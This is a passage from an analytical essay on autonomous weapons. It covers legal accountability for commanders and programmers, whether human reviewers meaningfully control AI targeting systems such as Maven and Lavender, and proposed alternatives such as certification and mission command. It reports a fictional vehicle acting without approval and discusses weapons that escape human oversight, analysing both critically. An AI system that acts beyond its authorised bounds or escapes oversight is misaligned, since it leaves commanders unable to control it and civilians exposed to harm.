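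This disagreement partly depends on what commanders are punished for. If it is for neglecting their own duty, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in one case, the subordinate's guilt matters less. The wording of Article 28, which makes commanders responsible for their forces' crimes, fits Spadaro's view better. The contrary proposal would also change the law for ordinary troops, because if the physical act were enough, commanders could be liable for any honest mistake by their soldiers that a court thought the commander should have foreseen.

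The other obstacle is that a commander cannot punish a drone or send it to a prosecutor, and Spadaro infers from this that the commander lacks effective control over it. This is the weakest step in her argument, because the judges who convicted Bemba defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them, or refer them to the authorities. Any one of these is enough, and a commander who can ground a drone can prevent its next attack. Buchan and Tsagourias would count repairing the software or withdrawing the weapon as repression, since the same judges said that "repress" can mean "restrain".

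### What prevention would involve

Both articles lead to much the same practical advice, whether they treat the weapon or its operator as the subordinate. Before an attack, commanders should make sure that engineers have tested the weapon and that operators know how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. Commanders need to know enough about the weapon to judge whether it can attack lawfully in that place, but they need not understand every line of code. They can also limit its search area and flight time.

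After an autonomous weapon has been used, commanders need reports on what it attacked. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction may leave nobody guilty, because nobody expected it, but that it puts both the operator and the commander on notice. They may then have to ground the weapon until engineers have fixed it. Buchan and Tsagourias also expect a commander to follow published reports of defects, install software that distinguishes targets better, and limit which updates install automatically. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour reliably. On that view, a commander who launches such a weapon is at fault for that decision, and the fact that nobody could intervene later is no defence.

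### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. His argument runs:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commander neither control nor can predict.
3. It would therefore be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for those choices.
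4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes choices that the adults who sent him do not control, but he is too young to bear full responsibility for those choices. Sparrow thought machines could be in the same position, autonomous enough to weaken other people's responsibility but not enough to be responsible themselves.

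The law on child soldiers suggests a way to fill this gap. In 2012 the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what any child did in battle. States could likewise make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon in conditions where it has not passed tests. People could then be punished for the decision to launch, though the law would not make anyone guilty of a particular killing that resulted.

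### Heller's reply

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, but the same is true of soldiers. If a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, he has not committed a war crime, however careless he was, and without a crime his commander is not liable either. There may also be nobody criminally responsible when a missile malfunctions, or when civilians arrive after someone has fired it. Heller therefore thinks critics must show that autonomous weapons would create a larger gap in criminal responsibility than soldiers do, and he sees no significant difference between the two.

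Two recent cases support his view about mistakes. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, but none faced criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

Whether the gap would be larger depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in ten incidents a year, five by mistake and five on purpose, while machines doing the same work cause four such incidents, all by accident. The number of incidents for which nobody is guilty falls from five to four, but their share rises from half to all. Heller's argument fits the number, but the share probably matters more to people who fear that armies will get used to describing every death as a malfunction.

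Another objection is that so many people design, approve and operate an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller replies that with more people involved, it is more likely that at least one knew about the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime.

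It is doubtful that the ICC could convict the programmer of aiding a crime, because the officer did not commit one. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act in order to make the crime easier. Prosecutors could instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer. But they would then have to show that the programmer intended the weapon to attack police or was virtually certain that it would, and knowing that it could not recognise their uniforms falls well short of that. Courts outside the ICC sometimes accept recklessness, so the programmer's guilt could depend on where the trial takes place.

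Heller is more convincing about commanders. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not identify the individual who committed a crime if they can show that he belonged to a group under the commander's control. A superior might therefore be convicted even if prosecutors cannot tell which operator or programmer was guilty, though they would still have to prove that one of them was.

### Sharing the blame

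Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion on moral grounds. He argues that responsibility in war is always shared between those who kill and those who direct them, citing the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. In 2006, Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl near Mahmudiyah, and Green killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had needed a waiver for his criminal record to join the army, and before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis.

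Schieman considers Green fully to blame, but he also blames the leaders who kept a man like that in combat. Their guilt does not reduce Green's. Similarly, a commander can be to blame for relying on a machine he should have known was unfit for the task, even though the machine is not to blame. Schieman worries more about a world where many people share the blame for killings by machines than about one where nobody is responsible.

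This is a good reply to Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be blamed, though it doesn't cover cases where everyone took proper care and the weapon still failed. It is a weaker argument that anyone would go to prison. Courts convicted Green and four other soldiers, but no officer. If prosecutors could not convict the leaders of a man who had announced that he wanted to kill, they will struggle to convict an engineer who underestimated an error rate.

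### One killing, two versions

Suppose a captain orders an attack on enemy fighters in an orchard and forbids attacking the village next to it. In one version, a sergeant leads a patrol into the village and shoots three farmers. In the other, a lieutenant launches an autonomous drone with the orchard as its search area, but a software fault takes it over the village, where it kills three farmers. The table shows the main charges under the Rome Statute.

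| | Patrol | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant or lieutenant | Murder or attacking civilians, if he knew they were civilians and meant to shoot them | The same crimes, if he meant the drone to kill civilians or was virtually certain that it would |
| Captain | Command responsibility, if the sergeant committed a crime and she meets the tests in Article 28 | Command responsibility, but only if the lieutenant or another subordinate committed a crime |
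| Programmer | Nobody in this position | A war crime, if he had the required intent or knowledge and his work caused the deaths in connection with the war |

If the sergeant mistook the farmers for fighters, probably nobody is guilty in either version, as Heller says. But a soldier who kills against orders has often chosen to, whereas a drone that does so has usually malfunctioned. If the sergeant knew they were farmers, he can be tried for murder. The captain may be liable too if she ignored earlier warnings about him or covered up the killings. Covering up the drone's accident would not make her liable under Article 28, because there would be no crime to punish.

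Now suppose the captain and the lieutenant launch the drone again after engineers tell them that the fault occurs on one flight in 50 and kills civilians each time. Spadaro and Heller are right that the two officers can no longer plead ignorance. But a 2 per cent risk is not virtual certainty, so the lieutenant may still not be guilty at the ICC, and in that case neither is the captain as his commander. Over 200 flights, the chance of at least one such killing is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. Whoever orders the whole campaign can therefore be nearly certain that civilians will die, even though the risk on any single flight is only 2 per cent. It is unclear whether a court would treat that near-certainty as intent to attack civilians.

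Other law covers some of these cases. *Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that a commander can breach humanitarian law without committing a war crime that the ICC could try. National military courts can also punish careless officers for dereliction of duty. In both versions, the farmers' families could seek compensation from the state without identifying a guilty individual, though they might struggle to get it.

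### Why accountability needs control

No army can guarantee that someone will be punishable for every wrongful death its soldiers cause, so it is unreasonable to demand that guarantee for autonomous weapons. Human control still matters, because courts hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or prevent. An army that fields weapons nobody can predict or stop therefore reduces the number of people a court could convict.

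Losing control of a soldier does not affect liability in the same way as losing control of a machine. A captain who has lost control of her sergeant may escape liability for the sergeant's crimes, but the sergeant can still be tried for them. If she and her lieutenant have both lost control of a drone, there may be nobody to try for what it does next, although whoever decided to launch it could still be tried for that decision.

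This is a reason for human control that holds even if soldiers cannot be fully controlled either, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. An army could satisfy it by naming an officer for each launch who knows the weapon's limits, can refuse to use it, receives reports of what it attacked and can ground it. That officer would have to answer for launching it carelessly. The Rome Statute mostly does not punish careless launches, so states would need to use their own military law or write a new offence.

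## Whether a human overseer adds real control

The comparison with soldiers also casts doubt on the value of human oversight. If people can mistake girls cutting grass for insurgents and a climbing airliner for a diving fighter, it isn't obvious what an army gains by having a person check a machine's targets.

How much control a human overseer adds depends less on how accurate the person is than on whether the person and the machine make different mistakes. If software is wrong about 10 per cent of the targets it proposes, and a reviewer notices four-fifths of those errors, only 2 per cent of the proposals are both wrong and approved. A reviewer who would do worse than the software when choosing targets alone can still catch its errors, just as a proofreader can correct a better writer.

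### What a reviewer needs

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *Beyond Killer Robots* that a formal place in the loop is not enough to give a human real control. Someone who reviews proposed targets needs time, authority to refuse, an understanding of how the software fails, and information that doesn't come from the software. The reviewer's errors must also differ from the software's.

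Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The table shows what different reviewers would let through.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, wrongly rejects 5% of correct targets | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Catches 10% of errors, rejects no correct targets | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
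| Rejects one target in ten at random | 90 | 810 | 10% |

A reviewer who rejects 10 per cent of targets at random will, on average, stop as many wrong attacks as one who catches 10 per cent of the errors. An army therefore can't show that its reviewers are useful merely by pointing out that they sometimes reject targets.

Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. That is long enough to look at a picture and read a summary, but probably too short to find older pictures of the same building and compare them. The army would need 84 reviewers to spend an hour on each target.

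Software that proposes targets faster than the staff it replaces can let more errors through, even if it is just as accurate, because reviewers have less time to check each target. Suppose the staff proposed 200 targets a day, of which 20 were wrong, and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, so that four wrong targets got through. If the software proposes 1,000 a day, of which 100 are wrong, and the hurried reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the errors, 90 get through.

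More time doesn't help a reviewer who checks targets against the same faulty data that produced them. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong targets come from an outdated database, and the reviewer checks every target against that database. She will approve all 60. If she catches 80 per cent of the other 40, she will still approve 68 wrong targets in total. A second reviewer using the same database would also miss the 60. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a similar problem after an attack. If commanders learn the results through the data systems that informed the decision, they may infer that the attack succeeded even though no one observed the outcome.

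A reviewer who knows where the software is weak can at least concentrate on those cases. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. On those figures, a reviewer should have been most suspicious in those conditions, though newer versions are probably better.

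### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado bomber that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, and says that units' habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed.

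The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled that the aircraft was friendly, was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not easily check with headquarters.

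The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It said that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every missile the Patriots engaged. Even a very low rate of false alarms could therefore produce more false targets than real ones. The task force wanted operators to have more control, along with the software, displays and training to use it.

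The Tornado case suggests that a human veto may not be sufficient. The crew had the authority not to fire, but they had almost no other information to check against what the screen showed.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classifies the *Vincennes* disaster as algorithm aversion, although the crew seem to have misread the ship's data more than distrusted it.

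Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

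Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A moderate amount of knowledge and experience seems to make people readier to defer. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias directly.

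In the newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking carefully, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the comparison group.

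Those percentages also include rounds in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of the rounds in which it was wrong, the predicted rates of following its recommendation were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in practice. The cadets still did much better, but even they sometimes followed a wrong recommendation when the answer was in front of them.

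Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI.

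The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when the experimenters described it as still in testing. For the public, the description made almost no difference.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that West Point's training was responsible. The cadets had volunteered for the study, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the test three years later. They were not tired or in danger. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Real targeting software often shows its recommendation first, so its reviewers may defer more than these participants did.

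Wrong advice from an automated system can mislead even experienced professionals. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

Better software can even make the reviewer worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 1,000 targets, someone who reviews 100 a day will meet an error about every ten days, and it is hard to stay suspicious for that long.

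### Human review in Gaza

The software that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used in Iran only recommends targets, but its use is the best available evidence of how high speed affects human review.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man.

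The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal requirements.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. That would put people more firmly in control of a different decision. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence decides to risk more mistakes across thousands of cases, without considering whether any particular man is a fighter.

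Israel used software to help produce targets, and its rules required a person to review them. How long reviewers typically took is still disputed, and there seem to be no public figures on how many recommendations they rejected.

### Human review in the war with Iran

American officials have been more open about using AI. According to *AI Plays a Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March that commanders could identify a target, choose how to attack it and order the attack, all within Maven. The military has maintained that humans make the final decisions.

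Some former officials doubt that human reviewers can make these decisions well at that pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, said the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day with a human still in the loop. The example above uses that number, but the military has not said how many reviewers it had.

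On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike and attributed it to the United States. More than 120 days later, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The findings of its investigation were still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

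Everything known about how the review failed therefore comes from the press, mostly from unnamed officials, and the accounts differ on whether AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years. But Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, wrote that officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg in September that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

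These accounts are compatible if people entered the wrong information years ago and Maven later recommended a target based on it. The school stood on land that had been part of a military base. Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school* cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the site as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016.

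The military had procedures for catching such errors. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officers were expected to check old data against newer imagery. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to notice the changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another missed chance, a note that identified the building as a school.

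This case seems similar to that of the reviewer with the outdated database, because people checked the target using information that apparently contained the original mistake. Albergotti thinks AI might have done better, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

The Pentagon had also removed a possible source of independent checks. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended it in 2025. Officials told her the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though that does not show it would have saved this school.

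US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Having software check people's work is sensible if it can find things they miss, but software that only reads the same database faster will approve the same school as a target.

### The case that meaningful control is impossible

Elke Schwarz, one of the critics who replied to Heller, had argued in 2018 that no procedure is likely to solve these problems. Her post on the law blog of the ICRC, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes three limits on human control:

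- **Cognitive.** People tend to use quick, automatic reasoning when they work with computers. It smooths over doubt, fits fragments into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence.
- **Epistemic.** AI handles only what someone has turned into data. It copes well with fixed categories such as chairs and cats, but less well with enmity or social relationships, and people may not be able to follow its calculations.
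- **Temporal.** Armies want these systems because they are fast, which leaves less time to intervene. Software that predicts and recommends also creates a sense of urgency.

Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit, but doubts that people can form an accurate enough mental model of an AI system to notice when it is failing. She also separates legal control from moral agency, because an operator could satisfy a legal definition of control and still gradually stop treating a killing as a decision they have to make.

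The neuroscientist Uri Maoz calls the idea that people can intervene in an AI-driven war an illusion, because nobody fully understands the inner workings of the systems they are supposed to oversee (*Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, Italian edition of MIT Technology Review, 2026). For example, software might label a building a command post with 91 per cent confidence because forty phones arrive there every morning and leave every afternoon. That pattern also fits a school, but a reviewer who sees only the label and the percentage wouldn't know that she might be approving a strike on one.

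She could still discover the mistake by looking at a recent photograph of the playground, without understanding the network. The opacity of learned systems is therefore most serious when there is no independent evidence about the target, or no time to get it. It is also more serious when a system plans a whole operation, because the plan may depend on hundreds of assumptions that a photograph could not confirm.

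The person who acts on a machine's output may get little information from it about the target. In 2019, during the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was a human judgement about who was inside.

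Schwarz's temporal limit clearly applies to a Phalanx gun or a Patriot battery, but much less to fixed targets. The building in Minab had been a school for about ten years. Any shortage of time to review it came from people's choices about the number of targets and the schedule.

### What improves review

Researchers have found ways to make people defer less to AI advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that made users decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Users followed wrong advice less often than when they received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked these interfaces least, which may tempt designers to leave them out.

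Explaining the software's recommendations is less promising on its own. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best designs prompt people to check a recommendation independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a targeting system, this could mean hiding the software's label until the reviewer has examined recent imagery from another source. That would add some minutes per target, so the army would need more reviewers or have to review fewer targets.

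The Afghan experience that Lewis studied also supports making decisions when there is more time. But the troops involved did not have such software, and there seems to be no public evidence yet that the changes after Minab have reduced errors.

An army could test how well its reviewers catch errors in the same way that airports test baggage screeners, using software that inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. It could add known errors to the list of proposed targets, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone attacked. If reviewers caught 20 of 200 planted errors, commanders would know that the review was stopping only about a tenth of such errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including outdated records, or the test would overstate how well the reviewers perform.

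### Someone to blame

In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), US Army officer Matthew Fecteau defends human review of the strikes on Iran, pointing out that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. But he concedes that they may increasingly confirm the software's logic without challenging it. A 2026 essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, is more pessimistic. It predicts that overloaded people will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to AI or change the system's settings without permission, leaving them with only an illusion of control.

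The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame to protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

An overseer has real control over whether a target is attacked if they would reject it on better evidence, can get that evidence before the attack, and can refuse without a superior routinely overruling or punishing them. An operator with ten seconds and a single screen may meet none of these conditions, even if they formally approve the attack. The same is true of an analyst whose commander wants a thousand targets by evening and treats every rejection as a delay.

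Petraeus, the former commander in Iraq, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the site in Minab. If that person had only the outdated record, the people with the most control over the outcome were those who maintained the database, set the pace of the campaign and cut the staff who might have checked the record.

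## Standards proposed in place of direct human control

A reviewer with ten seconds and an outdated record adds little control, so an army might do better to control its weapons in other ways. Researchers and officials have suggested at least five that don't require a person to approve each attack: counting a weapon's mistakes, testing it before anyone uses it, commanding it like a subordinate, regulating the people who launch it, and limiting where and for how long it operates.

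### Counting mistaken attacks

Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, proposed judging autonomous weapons by their results. An army would record how often these weapons attack the wrong target and compare that rate with other weapons'. To do this properly, the army would have to investigate every attack, including those that seemed to go well, and compare only missions of the same kind.

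Under this standard, an army could use a weapon that nobody can call back but might have to give up a closely supervised one with a worse record. The standard will appeal to anyone who cares mainly about how many civilians die, but it works only if people find out about the weapons' mistakes. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) expects that many strikes by autonomous weapons deep in enemy territory would go unobserved.

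Suppose autonomous munitions hit the wrong target in 10 per cent of attacks and piloted aircraft do so in 5 per cent. If investigators discover only three in ten of the munitions' mistakes, because nobody was watching the attacks, but eight in ten of the pilots', the official error rates will be 3 per cent and 4 per cent, and the munitions will wrongly appear more accurate.

An army also has no track record for a weapon it has never used, so someone has to approve the first flight for another reason, most obviously that the weapon has passed its tests.

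### Certifying the weapon before use

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). In the first of two layers, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The army and the manufacturer must then prove that the weapon can identify and attack such a target with better odds of success than a human.

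She explains the idea with two accidents. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers missed the error. In April 1994, American fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters they had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know that.

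Cummings classes the embassy bombing as a low-uncertainty attack, because buildings don't move and planners have days to check them. She thinks missiles such as the Tomahawk, which follows a digital map, already carry out such attacks better than pilots. The helicopter case was one of high uncertainty, in which a target appears unexpectedly and someone has to identify it fast. In 2019 she judged learned image recognition far too unreliable for this, since it could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. The technology has improved a good deal since, but she would still want proof that a weapon was significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If armies had that proof, she thinks they would be obliged to use the weapon.

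Heller's evidence about exhausted and frightened soldiers is the best defence of this proposal, because testers can take their time and are not under fire. His own standard is slightly lower, requiring only that a weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Nobody knows how often soldiers make mistakes, and both standards depend on that figure.

Certifying the weapon would not have saved the embassy, because the bomb went where people had sent it. For such cases Cummings relies on the first layer, where she says the line of accountability is quite clear. That seems optimistic after the strike on the school in Minab, for which the American government had still not directly accepted blame four months later.

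She also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield. This is sensible, because a company that has to pay for a mistake has more reason to look for it beforehand.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The army needs enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

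0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,740 in total to reach the same confidence. If each trial is an hour's flight, 3,000 trials take 125 days of continuous flying, or less if several weapons fly at once.

The test can also reject weapons that meet the standard. A weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 uses, half the failure rate the standard allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. An army with a deadline will be tempted to call the failure a fluke and leave it out of the results.

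The result holds only for the conditions tested. An army that wanted the same assurance for five kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in clear and bad weather, would need about 60,000 trials to cover the 20 combinations. Flying past the same 30 trucks 100 times does not count as 3,000 independent trials. If engineers change the recognition software, they have to show that the old results still apply or repeat the trials.

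Simulation helps, and engineers who understand why the weapon fails need not treat every combination as completely separate. But Cummings wrote that engineers did not yet know how to predict such errors. Certification is therefore more convincing for a narrow task in a stable setting than for a long war against an enemy that keeps changing how its vehicles look.

### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

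An army cannot test a lieutenant 3,000 times in each kind of terrain either. It trains her, tells her what it wants and relies on her judgement. This arrangement is called mission command, and Hepworth and colleagues propose extending it to machines. The commander would state the purpose, the limits and the events that the machine must report, and the machine would work out the rest. The researchers also suggest giving each robot the equivalent of a rank to show what it is fit to do.

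They illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks the vehicle to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves when the news arrives.

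Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise the 2020 study of which principles of mission command could apply to machines:

| Principle | 2020 study | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in both directions | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A shared picture of the task | Partly applies | Applies, in a purely functional sense |
| Acting on the commander's intent | Partly applies | Applies |
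| Following mission-style orders | Partly applies | Applies |
| Using initiative | Partly applies | Applies, within set bounds |
| Accepting risk | Applies | Applies |

Recent progress in AI supports some of these changes, since language models can now interpret spoken orders well. But a story is weak evidence, especially when its authors have decided that the machine's choice will turn out well. They also say that one-way trust may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it. Yet one of their main reasons for preferring command to control is that an enemy can cut the link that oversight depends on.

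The vehicle in the story was unarmed and trying to save a life. A weapon that showed the same initiative might fly beyond its search area because it inferred that its commander would want the target destroyed. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict what such a machine will do in every circumstance, and propose to shape its decisions with constraints and preferences instead. This assumes the constraints will hold in untested situations. They would also hold the whole unit of people and machines accountable, which fits military practice, but a criminal court would have no particular person to try.

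The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by the Australian researcher Kate Devitt, who meant something more cautious by it. She proposes that officers write "advance control directives" for weapons, much as patients write advance care directives to tell doctors which treatments to give if they later cannot speak for themselves. The officers would take the time to decide which actions a weapon may take in which situations, and would be responsible for those decisions even if the weapon later acted too fast for anyone to follow.

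In the story, a directive would have specified beforehand what the vehicle should do if it met an obstacle and lost its link. Hepworth and colleagues leave that to the vehicle's interpretation of the commander's intent. Devitt's approach makes it easier to know what someone authorised, but it helps little in situations the directive doesn't cover. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient mostly accepts risks to herself, while an officer accepts them on behalf of people who have not been asked.

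### Rules for the people who launch it

Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He argues that people are "always in control" of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them.

If designing and tasking a weapon counts as controlling it, every weapon is under human control. A crew that designed and tasked a munition, then launched it over a crowded market with no limits on what it could attack, would meet this definition. The Morris worm was also under its author's control in this sense, though he could not stop it. The claim is a fair reminder that people remain responsible, but it can't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

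Deveraux leaves that to four sets of rules, which are much more useful:

- **Certification.** Here this means certifying people, not weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions, and one organisation would be in charge of training and doctrine.
- **Authority.** Policy would state which commanders may launch which weapons. A division or joint task force might control those that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could launch less controversial ones.
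- **Restrictions.** Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may go without human contact.
- **Accountability.** Units would investigate attacks on the wrong target and report them to a shared database, as the American military does with aviation accidents.

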